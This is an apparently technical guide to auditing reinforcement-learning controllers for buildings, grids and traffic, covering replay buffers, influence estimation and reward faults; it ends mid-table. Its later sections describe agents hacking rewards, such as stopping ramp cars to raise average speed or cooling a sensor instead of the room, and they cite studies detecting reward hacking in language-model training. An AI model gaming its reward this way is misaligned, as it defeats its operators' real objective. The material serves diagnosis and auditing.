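In *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization*, Panahi, Patterson and colleagues (2024) found that a noisy reward at the end of a simulated 50-state chain hurt the simplest form of prioritization, even with tuned settings. They suggest that drawing a few records too often can also make a neural network overestimate the value of nearby states, which produces more large errors and more draws. In control tasks, none of the prioritized versions they tried consistently beat uniform sampling.

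Stored priorities can also be out of date. Implementations commonly update a record's priority only when they sample that record, so a stored priority may have been computed from the network as it was thousands of updates earlier.

### Taking stock of a buffer

An inventory of the buffer can suggest which records to test, and it can show that the record an analyst is looking for doesn't exist. The analyst can start with coverage, dividing the states by quantities an engineer would recognize, such as outdoor temperature and cooling load, and counting the records and different actions in each division. If 40,000 records come from hot afternoons and all of them have a setpoint of 6 °C, the estimate for 9 °C on those afternoons is an extrapolation from other conditions. Deleting records won't fix this gap in the data. Random exploration fills such gaps slowly. A learner that picks a random action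 1% of the time has about 10,000 random actions in a buffer of a million, spread over every condition it has met.

The age of the records matters as well. *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) defines a record's age as the number of updates since the learner collected it. The paper reports experiments on Rainbow, an off-policy learner for Atari games. Rainbow normally keeps a million records, the oldest of which are 250,000 updates old. The median result across 14 games was 57% worse when the oldest records were 2.5 million updates old, and 17% better when they were only 25,000 updates old. The learners with younger records also collected ten times as much new data per update, so age doesn't explain the whole difference.

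In two games with rare rewards, however, learners with a buffer of ten million records did much worse when those records were all recent, apparently because they failed to find the reward. An analyst should therefore count rare events separately before dismissing old records. In a power-grid controller's buffer, for example, the oldest records might be the only examples of a particular fault.

Fedus and colleagues also found that increasing the buffer from one million to ten million records improved Rainbow by 29% but barely affected its simpler predecessor, the deep Q-network. They traced the difference to Rainbow's use of n-step returns. The same change to a buffer can affect two learners differently, which is another reason an inventory of its contents can't measure influence.

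Age is also a rough guide to how much the policy has changed since it produced a record. *Headroom-Drift Replay* (2026), which concerns language models, reports that older records were less likely to pass a test of compatibility with the current policy. But the records that passed and those that failed overlapped substantially in age, and some of the newest failed. If the buffer stores the probability of each action when it was taken, a better method is to divide the current policy's probability by the stored one. A ratio far from 1 means the policy has become much more or much less likely to take that action.

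Several copies of a controller may also collect records at the same time, some using outdated parameters. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) therefore treats both where a record came from and when it was used as causes of what the network learns.

The comparison with the current policy can also matter during training. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) describes an earlier method, ReF-ER, that ignores a record's contribution to an update if the probability ratio falls outside set limits. Under such a rule, the learner can draw a record hundreds of times without learning from it.

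The buffer at the end of training may hold only a small part of what the learner used. In the experiments of Fedus and colleagues, a full Atari run collected 200 million records, so a buffer of one million holds only the last 0.5%. A faulty record among the other 99.5% could have shaped the parameters before the learner overwrote it.

### Learning too much from the beginning

Early records can harm training even when nothing is wrong with them. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) studied soft actor-critic, an off-policy learner with separate networks for the policy and the Q-function, on a simulated four-legged robot. They updated the learner 100,000 times on only its first 100 records, then resumed normal training. It still hadn't recovered after almost a million new records. They call this primacy bias, a tendency to overfit early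 experience in a way that harms later learning.

No one would deliberately train a controller that way, but nine updates per step also made the learner perform badly. Nikishin and colleagues then gave the failed learner's buffer to a new copy with fresh parameters, which improved rapidly and approached the best possible performance. The stored data was good enough to learn from, and the first learner failed because of how it had used that data.

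To find a suspicious record's effect, the analyst has to repeat the original training schedule without it, adding every other record when it originally arrived and running the same number of updates in between. If retraining on the final buffer without the record produces a good controller, that doesn't show the record was at fault, because retraining on the complete buffer might produce one too.

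As a remedy, Nikishin and colleagues reset part or all of the network at intervals while keeping the buffer. For soft actor-critic, this raised a typical score across tasks from 501 to 656, though some tasks didn't benefit. Resetting all the parameters also helps with tracing, because a record overwritten in the buffer before the last reset can affect the final controller only through its influence on data collected later.

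Kang and colleagues found that resets weren't enough, because the learner still drew old records more often. In their test on a simulated humanoid, the prediction error on new records rose as training went on, despite seven resets. Their alternative reduces the weight of record $i$ at time $t$ to

$$w_{t,i} = \max\left(\tau,\,(1-\epsilon)^{t-i}\right)$$

With their settings of $\epsilon = 0.0001$ and $\tau = 0.1$, a record's chance of being drawn, relative to the newest record's, halves after about 6,900 new records and stops falling after about 23,000. At five-minute steps, those are 24 days and 80 days. Combining this sampling with a network that grows during training improved final scores by 53% and 27% on two tasks compared with resets alone, but those figures don't show how much of the gain came from the sampling. *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous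 Control* (2026) combines a similar decay with prioritized replay, on the grounds that a controller may have little left to learn from a new record.

A network can stop learning for reasons other than old records. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* lists others, including units that no longer respond to any input and weights that grow too large. *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025) describes a method that allows up to 32 updates per step by normalizing what the network computes, without changing the records. So if a traffic controller fails to learn from a year of new road layouts, its first month of data may not be the cause. Training a fresh network on the same buffer can help check this. If the new network handles the new layouts, the data are adequate and the problem comes from the old network's history.

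### Switching off the part that learned from a group of records

Hiraoka and colleagues try to test the influence of stored experiences without retraining. Their method, Policy Iteration with Turn-over Dropout (PIToD), trains different parts of the network on different experiences, so that it can later switch off the parts that learned from a particular group of them.

In their experiments, the policy and the Q-function each consist of 20 small networks, or blocks. The software divides the records into groups of 5,000 in order of arrival. It assigns each group a mask, $m_i$, which is a random list of 20 zeros and ones. When the learner draws a record, it uses and updates only the blocks that have a one in that group's mask, ten on average. To estimate the group's influence, the software flips the mask, so that $w_i = 1 - m_i$, and runs the controller on the blocks that never trained on the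 group. The score is

$$L(\pi_{w_i}) - L(\pi)$$

where $\pi$ is the full policy. As with leave-one-out, a positive score means that the group did harm if $L$ is the return.

In an invented example, a cooling controller has four blocks, A to D. The mask for two weeks when an energy meter was faulty selects A and C. On a test day, the full controller uses 500 kilowatt-hours, while B and D alone use 470. Reward is the negative of energy use, so the score is −470 − (−500), or +30, and the data from those two weeks appears to have harmed the controller's performance.

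Hiraoka and colleagues grouped records because a single record had negligible influence on performance in their early experiments. At five-minute steps, a group of 5,000 records covers about 17 days. The four-hour grid fault would make up about 1% of its group, so an engineer could at most use a bad score to identify which 17-day period to search.

Hiraoka, Onishi and Tsuruoka (2023) gave every record its own mask in their earlier version, *Which Experiences Are Influential for Your Agent?*. They kept 90% of the masked units active in training, which left only 10% for the test. Scoring one record took about 10 milliseconds, while retraining took about 8,000 seconds. They found that a learner that failed at the simulated humanoid task depended heavily on the oldest 40% of its records, whereas more successful learners depended more on recent ones. They didn't check the scores against retraining,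 and the later finding that single records hardly matter makes such fine-grained scores hard to trust.

PIToD is much faster than leave-one-out. On the same humanoid task, influence estimation took about 140,000 seconds, or 1.6 days, which the paper rounds to one day. The paper's 462-day estimate for leave-one-out is for removing 300 groups of records in turn, with a training run of about a day and a half for each. Removing the 1.5 million records one at a time would take 5,000 times as long.

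### Whether the scores are right

To check accuracy, Hiraoka and colleagues measured how each group affected the learner's performance on that same group. The Q-function should predict a group's records better when it uses the blocks trained on them than when it uses the others. The score had the expected sign for more than 90% of the stored records for each of the four simulated robots. In the equivalent test for the policy, the share was more than 70% for Hopper, a one-legged robot, more than 80% for Walker2d and Ant, and more than 90% for Humanoid. Guessing would give 50%.

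This is weak evidence because a network normally fits its own training data better than data it hasn't seen. The test mostly confirms that the masks worked. It doesn't show that the scores are the right size or that they predict the effect on the return. The team never retrained without a group to check this. By their timing, five such runs would have taken about eight days.

The paper also gives a proof that the flipped mask removes a group's influence. The proof assumes that the group dominates the blocks its mask selects, so that all other groups have a negligible effect on them. But with 300 groups and 20 blocks, each block trains on about 150 groups, and none is likely to dominate. In the cooling example, suppose the mask for an ordinary fortnight selects B and C. The learner computes its target for those records using both blocks, and C has already learned from the faulty meter. B therefore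 learns from a distorted target, and running B and D alone doesn't fully remove the fault. It also doesn't remove the fault's effect on data collected later, and neither does frozen-log removal.

Masks can also be too similar to tell groups apart. On average, two masks agree on half of their blocks. According to the paper's appendix, greater overlap is very unlikely, but its formula implies that 41% of pairs agree on more than half of 20 blocks. With 300 groups, each group's mask matches those of about six other groups on at least 15 blocks, so switching off one group mostly switches off those six too.

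Hiraoka and colleagues improved poorly performing controllers by switching off groups of stored experiences. They ran ten trials on each robot and looked at the two with the lowest returns. At intervals during training, they measured the return with each group switched off and kept the best result if it beat the full controller. In Hopper, this raised the average return of the two trials from about 1,000 to over 3,000. In Humanoid, the same procedure for the Q-function reduced its estimation error from about 30 to about 20 on their scale.

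Such a repair would be useful to an operator, but it doesn't prove that the removed records were harmful. The Hopper run ended with 125 groups, so the team was choosing the best of 125 controllers, each made of a random selection of about half the blocks. If no group did any harm and the controllers' returns were normally distributed with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 800, the best of 125 independent controllers would still be expected to score just over 3,000. The real spread may be smaller, and overlapping masks make the controllers less varied, but the comparison needs a control, such as the best of 125 random masks that belong to no group. Neither the main text nor the appendices include this test.

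In some of the harmful Hopper records, the robot stumbled or fell. But a one-legged robot falls often while learning to hop, so many groups of records would include falls.

The closest thing to a control is an experiment in which the team planted faulty records. Halfway through training on eight other simulated tasks, they inserted 5,000 records with rewards multiplied by −100. In seven of the eight tasks, these records strongly influenced their own prediction error. Sorting the log by reward would probably have found such extreme records too, so a fault of ordinary size would be a better test.

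When the team scored groups by their effect on the accuracy of the Q-function, the planted records appeared helpful and other records appeared harmful, so an investigator who removed the worst-scoring group would have removed the wrong one. The team suspects that the planted records interfered with learning from the rest. Returns improved after repair, especially for a simulated fish, but the paper doesn't report whether the best mask was the one for the planted records.

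Measuring the return for so many masks took as many as 3 million extra steps, twice the length of the longest training runs. At five minutes per step, this would take 28 years in a real building, so this kind of repair requires a simulator. The operator also has to choose PIToD before training begins. The masks change how the network learns, and the simplest version reduced returns until the team added the blocks and a form of normalization. An operator could retrain an existing controller with masks, but this would produce a different controller, possibly shaped by different records.

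## How a reward signal produces unwanted behavior, and how to audit it

Influence scores identify the records that shaped a controller. If the rewards in those records were wrong, the most influential records may still look ordinary, because the learner responded as it should to the rewards it received. To find out whether the reward is at fault, an investigator has to distinguish four quantities that people often call by the same name.

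The intended objective is what the operator wants, such as comfortable rooms at low cost. The coded reward is the function written in the training software, for example the negative of energy use, minus one point for each degree above 24 °C. The delivered reward is the number that reaches the learner after any sensor error, delay, clipping or scaling. The value estimate is the learner's prediction of the total future delivered reward. A different fault can arise at each of the three steps between these, and a fourth can arise even when all the rewards are correct.

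| Fault | Where it arises | Example in a cooled building |
|---|---|---|
| Misspecification | Between the intended objective and the coded reward | The code averages the temperature of all rooms, so one hot room goes unpunished |
| Corruption | Between the coded reward and the delivered reward | A sensor reads two degrees low, so the learner receives no penalty for a hot room |
| Estimation error | Between the delivered reward and the value estimate | The learner overestimates the savings from a late start |
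| Goal misgeneralization | Between the training conditions and new ones | People always arrived at eight during training, so the controller cools by the clock |

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) uses "corruption" for both of the first two faults. Its examples include a program that won points in a boat-racing game by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets while losing every race, and an imagined house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. Distinguishing the two faults helps an investigator because rewriting the code won't repair a faulty sensor.

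Estimation errors can occur even when the reward is correct. Suppose ten setpoints would each use 400 kilowatt-hours, and the learner's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 10. Q-learning uses the lowest estimate, which will be about 385 on average, so the learner's prediction includes a saving that doesn't exist. A wrong advantage estimate is also an estimation error. An auditor can check for these errors by comparing the predicted values with the returns that followed under the same policy.

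### A coded reward that leaves something out

Almost every coded reward simplifies what the operator wants. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when this is safe. They call two reward functions hackable if some pair of policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ exists for which

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns under the two functions. If one function is the intended objective and the other is the coded reward, a learner could then improve its score while making the real result worse.

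Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the coded reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks two policies in the opposite order to the owner's true reward. If it counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. Wrong weights can have the same effect. A coded reward of 1 per room is safe when the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3, the robot may clean the attic and the bedroom (worth 2.5 together) instead of the kitchen.

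The robot has only eight possible policies. For the full range of policies that act partly at random, Skalse and colleagues prove that two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them rates all policies as equal. A return is a sum of rewards, each multiplied by how often the policy takes that action in that state, so unless the two functions agree completely, some change in those frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other. Safe simplifications do exist for finite lists of policies, under a mild condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects, but this result is of limited use because training usually adjusts continuous parameters. The same paper proves a similar impossibility for learners that exploit errors in a model of their environment, with no exception for finite lists. A controller trained on an inaccurate model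 of its plant can therefore earn rewards that the real plant would never give.

Nearly every coded reward is hackable in this sense, so hackability alone is not evidence that a particular controller has gone wrong. Skalse and colleagues mention a 2022 study in which Pan and colleagues deliberately built imperfect rewards for nine settings and found that optimizing them led to hacking in five. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical test. It starts from a coded reward that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, and counts the result as reward hacking only if the trained controller does worse than the base policy on the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than the one from Skalse and colleagues.

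For a building, the natural base policy is the hand-written rules that the controller replaced. Suppose the operator rates those rules at 70 out of 100. A controller rated 60 is hacking its reward, but one rated 75 isn't, even if a better reward would have produced one rated 85.

### When the reward was right

In goal misgeneralization, a controller stays competent in new conditions but pursues something other than what the reward measured. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game that gives a reward only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the controller generally ignored the coin and ran to the end, avoiding obstacles as skillfully as before.

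Running right and reaching the coin had earned the same reward, so training did not distinguish between them. When just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins, the program pursued the coin much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which training with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for the program to find them anywhere. Other tasks may require more variation. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues found that the program kept heading for the usual corner until the region where the prize could appear was quite large.

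Langosco and colleagues also give a simple way to tell misgeneralization from reward misspecification. A controller with a misspecified reward scores well on the coded reward while doing something unwanted, whereas one that misgeneralizes scores badly. The investigator has to compute the score in the conditions where the unwanted behavior occurred, because both controllers would score well in training.

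A low score could also mean that the controller can't cope with the new conditions. To distinguish the two cases, an investigator can check whether its behavior is still purposeful. If the office's opening time moves from eight to ten, a controller that still reliably makes the empty building comfortable by eight has kept its skill and is following the clock. An investigator with a simulator can test this by varying the arrival time and checking whether the start of cooling shifts with it. Influence scores can't identify days that aren't in the log, but a count of the logged arrival times would at least show that they never varied.

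Inspecting the learner's value function may seem an easier way to identify the controller's goal, but it can mislead. In the CoinRun experiments, the policy and the value function learned different wrong goals from the same correct rewards. The value estimate was high near the end wall whether or not a coin was visible. Yet when the researchers let the program pass through the wall, it did so in all 114 trials in which it got there, leaving the spot that its value function rated highest.

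### Recomputing the rewards

The investigator starts an audit by running the archived reward code on the raw measurements, record by record, and comparing each result with the reward the learner stored. If there are differences, the investigator can usually identify the cause from their pattern.

If the delivered rewards are all half the recomputed ones, the software has scaled them, which doesn't affect the choice of best policy. If they match the recomputed rewards from one record earlier, they arrive one step late, and the learner has been crediting each action with the result of the previous one. If they never fall below some limit, the software clips them. With a limit of −10, rewards of −12 and −40 both reach the learner as −10, so training doesn't favor the better step over the worse one. Some software rescales rewards using running statistics, in which case the investigator also needs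 the history of the scaling factor.

Adding the same constant to every reward does not change which policy is best for a plant that runs indefinitely, but it can if an episode can end early. When every step has a negative reward, a controller can avoid later penalties by causing an early shutdown.

A recomputed reward can match the logged reward exactly when both are wrong, because both can depend on the same faulty sensor. Suppose comfort ends at 24 °C and the reward loses one point for each degree above that. The room is at 25.5 °C, but the sensor reads 23.5 °C, so the learner receives no penalty when it should lose 1.5 points. An investigator who recomputes the reward from the logged temperature uses the same 23.5 °C and also gets a penalty of zero. A second, independent sensor that reads 25.5 °C would reveal the missing penalty.

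More analysis of the original log can't replace the second sensor. Everitt and colleagues prove this for rewards between 0 and 1. For any true reward function $R$ and any way of corrupting it, the opposite function, $1 - R$, can be corrupted to deliver the same rewards. A learner sees identical data in both cases, but a policy that does well in one does badly in the other. They conclude that without further assumptions, no policy's worst-case loss can be less than half that of the worst possible policy. Assuming that only a few states are corrupt isn't enough either. They construct cases with two corrupt states in which a learner that knows rewards may be corrupt still does almost as badly as possible.

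Information about a state from somewhere else does help. Everitt and colleagues show that a learner can find the true reward of a state if it can check the state from a place known to be reliable, or from more than $2q$ places when at most $q$ are corrupt. Similarly, if two thermometers disagree, at least one is wrong, but the readings alone don't reveal which. Three are enough to tell if no more than one is faulty, and so is a single check with a recently calibrated handheld instrument. The sensors must fail independently, however, and three on the same sunny wall may all be wrong together.

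The gap between two sensors' readings can also depend on what the controller does. If one sensor hangs next to an air vent, opening that vent fully cools the sensor much more than the room. A controller that tries many actions will learn to remove the penalty this way, even though the room is still warmer than the sensor reads. The investigator should plot the gap against the controller's actions as well as against time. A constant gap suggests poor calibration, while a gap that widens whenever the controller opens one vent suggests that the controller has learned to exploit it.

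Whether a new sensor fixes the behavior depends on how the training software used the old one. If the faulty reading went into both the state and the reward, the controller learned to keep the *reading* below 24 °C. With an accurate sensor, it will act to keep the room below 24 °C, although its estimate of how quickly the room warms may be slightly off. If the state came from an accurate sensor and only the reward used the faulty one, the controller learned that 25.5 °C brings no penalty. It will keep allowing that temperature until someone corrects the rewards and retrains it.

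### Splitting the reward into components

A correct reward total can hide which component drove a decision. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, recommends logging every run in full, with a separate value for each reward component and flags for suspicious behavior, because the total rises when a learner games the reward and so can't reveal the problem. The advice also applies to a plant, where energy, comfort and equipment wear are natural components.

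The importance of a reward component depends on how much it differs between the available actions, both immediately and over the hours that follow. Its average size is a poor guide. If a building uses 300 kilowatt-hours whatever the controller does, energy will dominate the average reward, but a comfort penalty of 3 may still determine every action.

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, obtain these long-run differences by learning a separate Q-function for each component. The components add up to the usual value, $Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$. Suppose a cooling controller predicts these costs for the rest of the day:

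| Action | Energy cost | Comfort cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-cool | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Wait | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The controller waits rather than pre-cooling because waiting is 4 better on energy, which outweighs being 3 worse on comfort. When there are many components, Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten the explanation to the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. If waiting also saved 0.5 in equipment wear, the short explanation would still list only energy, because the energy advantage of 4 already exceeds the comfort disadvantage of 3.

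The split also shows how close the decision was. If the comfort penalty has a weight of $w$, the total penalty is $6 + w$ for pre-cooling and $2 + 4w$ for waiting. The two are equal when $w = 4/3$, and above that weight pre-cooling has the lower penalty. If an operator thinks comfort deserves twice its present weight, the present weight is a likely reason for the hot mornings.

This calculation only re-ranks fixed estimates, though. Each cost in the table covers the rest of the day and assumes that the existing controller, using the old weight, makes every decision after the first action. A controller retrained with a higher weight would also behave differently later in the day. Suppose that waiting and then cooling harder at ten o'clock would cost 4.2 for energy and 2 for comfort. At the old weight of 1, the total is 6.2, so the existing controller doesn't do it. At a weight of 1.5, pre-cooling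 costs 7.5, waiting as before costs 8, and waiting and then cooling harder costs 7.2. Re-ranking the old estimates favors pre-cooling, but the retrained controller would still wait.

Re-ranking helps in this case, since 7.5 is better than 8. If the estimates are accurate, choosing the action that scores best under the new weights never does worse, under those weights, than keeping the old policy. Re-ranking takes one step of improvement, while retraining can take many.

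The estimates also have to describe one policy. Juozapaitis and colleagues update each component towards

$$r_c + \gamma\,Q_c(s', a^+), \qquad a^+ = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_c Q_c(s', a')$$

so every component assumes the same next action, the one with the best total. They prove that the components then converge to the correct values when the learner stores them in a table. An earlier method, HRA, let each component assume the next action that suited it best. In a small grid world, its program stood directly below a treasure and walked into a wall until the episode ended. Its "gold" estimate assumed that it would fetch some gold next, its "treasure" estimate assumed that it would take the treasure, and the sum made staying put look better than either.

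*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan and Archer, 2022) extended the approach to learners with a separate policy network. Its version of soft actor-critic performed about as well as the original, and it added a measure of how much each component influences decisions. But the components come from the value function, and in CoinRun the value function and the policy had learned different goals, so an investigator should check that the policy prefers the action with the best total. If the original training didn't save components, an investigator can learn them afterwards by holding the policy fixed and observing what follows its actions.

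Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) tested reward decomposition and summaries of a program's behavior in two user studies, reported in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Reward decomposition generally helped people identify a program's priorities more than the summaries did, but the summaries gave some additional help when two programs' priorities were nearly the same.

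### Which patterns of behavior set the balance

Reward decomposition explains one choice at a time. Rajapakse and colleagues use their method, TREX, to find longer patterns that favor one objective over another, by removing clusters of behavior and training substitute policies. Their clearest result comes from the two-legged HalfCheetah robot, with speed and energy saving weighted equally.

| Training data for the substitute | Speed score | Energy-saving score |
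|---|---|---|
| All clusters | 1,781 | 2,129 |
| Without cluster 0 | 2,387 | 1,813 |
| Without cluster 2 | 1,273 | 2,360 |

The robot takes short, slow hops in cluster 0 and longer, faster strides in cluster 2, so both changes make sense. (The paper's discussion section gives the opposite result for cluster 0, but the scores match the description of the movements.) When speed had three quarters of the weight, removing any one cluster changed each score by less than 5%.

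Rajapakse and colleagues rank clusters by how far their removal tilts the balance,

$$\left|\,w_1\,\Delta R^1 - w_2\,\Delta R^2\,\right|$$

where $\Delta R^i$ is the relative loss on objective $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. The published scores for HalfCheetah leave out the weights, while those for the other two robots include them. Cluster 0 therefore has a score of 0.488 instead of 0.244, and comparing scores between robots would be misleading.

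The substitute policies are a bigger problem. With a quarter of the weight on speed, the finished controller for a simulated swimming robot scored 51 for speed, and the substitute trained on all of its clusters scored 70. This 36% difference is larger than the effect of any removal, since none changed the substitute's score by more than 28%, so the explanation may describe the substitute better than the controller.

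The controllers in this study take the weights as an input and were trained on many combinations, so changing the weights doesn't require retraining. Raising the weight on speed from a quarter to three quarters raised the HalfCheetah controller's speed score from 1,033 to 2,442 and lowered its energy-saving score from 2,417 to 1,741. With a building controller of this type, an operator could raise the comfort weight in a simulator and see whether the controller pre-cools, as long as the new weight was within the range used in training.

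### Following the reward and the objective through training

The next step is to evaluate saved checkpoints on both the coded reward and an independent measure of the intended objective, such as complaints, journey times or readings from sensors not used in training. Skalse and colleagues describe a typical pattern from earlier studies, in which both measures improve at first, then performance on the intended objective suddenly collapses while the coded reward keeps rising.

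If the two measures diverge in this way and the measurements are sound, the coded reward is misspecified. If the delivered reward rises while the same formula applied to independent sensors gives a falling score, the reward signal is corrupted. If the delivered reward levels off or falls, the learner is failing at the task it received, and estimation error is a more likely cause. Goal misgeneralization will show up only if the evaluation includes conditions that training lacked.

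The point at which the measures separate shows which rounds of training to search for influential records. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied automated auditors that looked for this point in language-model training. In the three successful cases, the auditor sampled checkpoints across the whole run, found two between which the behavior had changed, and kept narrowing the interval. An auditor that looked only at the first and last checkpoints could detect the hacking but not when it began. If a controller has 1,000 checkpoints and changed its behavior once, halving the interval each time finds the change in about ten evaluations. The paper warns that its cases mostly left visible traces in the text and that subtler ones may be harder to find.

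Researchers have also recently built tools to detect reward hacking automatically. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) built detectors for six kinds of reward hacking and applied them to 15,247 training episodes from 15 environments, including Atari games and simulated robots. They found that the rate of hacking depended strongly on how frequent the rewards were and how well they matched the true objective. A detector tuned on games may therefore have quite different error rates in a power grid or an office.

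*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that good and exploitative answers from a language model can both receive high rewards, so its detector examines the internal activations of the neural network that produces the rewards. Most plant controllers get their rewards from a formula of a few lines rather than a neural network, so an auditor must measure the objective independently.

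### Comparing two versions of a reward

Engineers often change a reward function during development, and an investigator may want to know whether a change could matter before training again. Comparing the reward values directly is misleading, because some changes alter the values without affecting which policy is best. Doubling every reward is one such change. Another is potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for some function $\Phi$ of the state. Shaping might give a bonus for moving a room towards its target temperature and take it back when the room drifts away.

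Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, designed a distance called EPIC that ignores both kinds of change. It first converts each reward function to a standard form. Let $m(x)$ be the average reward for a step from state $x$ when the action and the next state are chosen at random, and let $\bar{m}$ be the average of $m$ over random states. The standard form replaces the reward $r$ for a step from $s$ to $s'$ with

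$$r - m(s) + \gamma\,m(s') - \gamma\,\bar{m}$$

The three added terms cancel any shaping. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of records, and the distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. The distance runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for exactly opposite ones.

In one small grid world, two reward functions that looked very different had a distance of 0 because one was a rescaled and shaped version of the other. Another pair had a distance of 0.27, a correlation of about 0.85, although both led to the same best route when every move succeeded. Watching a trained controller in that grid would not have revealed the difference, but when moves could slip sideways, one of the two functions made it worthwhile to take a detour to stay away from a cliff.

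A small distance also limits how much an operator can lose by optimizing the wrong reward. If $R_A$ is the true reward, the loss from using the best policy for $R_B$ is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A, R_B)$$

where $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ is the typical size of a reward and $K$ is larger when the chosen records cover the two best policies poorly. The limit is loose. If every reward is 1 or −1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, two returns can't differ by more than 200 anyway. Even with ideal coverage ($K = 1$), the formula gives less than 200 only if the distance is below 0.125, a correlation of about 0.97. *STARC* (2023) proves a related weakness, that no distance built like EPIC can limit the loss as a fixed share of the range of returns that policies can actually achieve.

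Coverage also matters in practice. Gleave and colleagues designed a maze reward called Mirage that was identical to the true reward except near one rarely visited spot, where it gave a higher reward than the real goal did. Its measured distance from the true reward was only 0.017 on records from random exploration and 0.00005 on an expert's records. Yet policies trained on Mirage had an average return of −30.4 by the true reward, compared with −5.2 for policies trained on the true reward. Mixing the two sets of records raised the distance to 0.397, because the mixture covered that spot. A log of a building run under its old control rules would miss such differences just as the expert's records did, because it contains few of the states that a learner might find and exploit.

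Another difficulty is that the standard form pairs states at random. For a building, computing it might require the reward for a room going from 20 °C to 35 °C in five minutes. A written formula gives a value for such cases, but *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a reward learned from data can be inaccurate for them because they lie outside its training data. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) examines the related problem of having only a small sample of the possible records.

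In an audit, EPIC is most useful for ruling out changes to the reward code that didn't affect the best policy. If two versions of the code have a distance of zero over records with broad coverage, they have the same best policy, though shaping can still affect how quickly a learner finds it. EPIC can't compare the coded reward with the intended objective unless someone also writes the objective as a formula, and rewards are often misspecified because that is hard to do.

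### Changing one component and retraining

The steps so far narrow down the possible causes. To test one, the investigator changes a single component, retrains, and checks whether the unwanted behavior goes away. As when removing data, the investigator also needs to retrain the unchanged version, using several random seeds for each version.

If the learner uses stored records, the investigator has to recompute the reward in every record, or the old reward will keep influencing the new controller. A learner that gathers its own data also has to collect it again under the corrected reward. In the sensor case, this means restoring the missing 1.5 points wherever the independent sensor shows the room was at 25.5 °C, and using the accurate sensor for all new data.

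Trying several values is more informative than trying one. In the cooling example, re-ranking the old estimates suggested that the controller would start to pre-cool above a comfort weight of 4/3. A controller retrained with the three options described would begin cooling harder at ten o'clock once the weight passed 1.1, but would not pre-cool until it passed 1.8. An operator who tested only a weight of 1.5 would see the controller still waiting every morning and might wrongly conclude that the comfort weight did not affect the waiting.

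## Reward faults found in traffic, building and grid controllers

### Stopping cars to raise the average speed

A traffic controller exploited its reward on a simulated highway. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt used PPO to train a policy that drives a few automated cars among many simulated human drivers. Cars on an on-ramp have to merge into the main traffic. The policy receives the position and speed of each automated car and its neighbors, and sets each automated car's acceleration. The intended objective was short commutes with little acceleration or braking, but the coded reward used the average speed of all the cars instead of commute time.

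Policies with small networks learned to merge, which slightly slowed the cars on the highway. Policies with larger networks stopped the automated cars on the ramp and never let them merge. The highway cars then did not have to slow down, and because they greatly outnumbered the cars on the ramp, the average speed rose even though the people on the ramp remained stuck.

An invented example shows how average speed and average travel time can rise together. Suppose 40 cars are on the highway and 2 are on the ramp, each with a kilometer to go. If the 2 merge, all 42 travel at 20 meters per second and take 50 seconds. If the 2 stop on the ramp, the other 40 travel at 22 meters per second and take about 45 seconds. Stopping the 2 cars raises the average speed from 20 to almost 21 meters per second, but once they have waited five minutes, the average travel time has risen from 50 to 58 seconds,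 and it keeps rising as they wait.

The behavior appeared suddenly as the networks grew. The coded reward jumped, and the true reward fell sharply. A developer who tested the reward on a small network would have seen nothing wrong. For the same reason, an investigator who retrains a smaller network to save time could wrongly conclude that a faulty reward is sound.

Pan and colleagues labeled 7 of 23 policies trained for this task as problematic. One of the researchers assigned the labels by comparing the policies' true rewards, and the team left out ambiguous cases, so 7 of 23 isn't a failure rate. They also tried three other faulty traffic rewards. Measuring speed only near the merge and penalizing lane changes too lightly led to poor results, but penalizing acceleration too lightly did not.

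These experiments varied the network size but left the faulty reward in place. *Correlated Proxies* changed the reward on the same merging task, using five random seeds for each version.

| How the policy was trained | Median true reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| On average speed | −57.38 |
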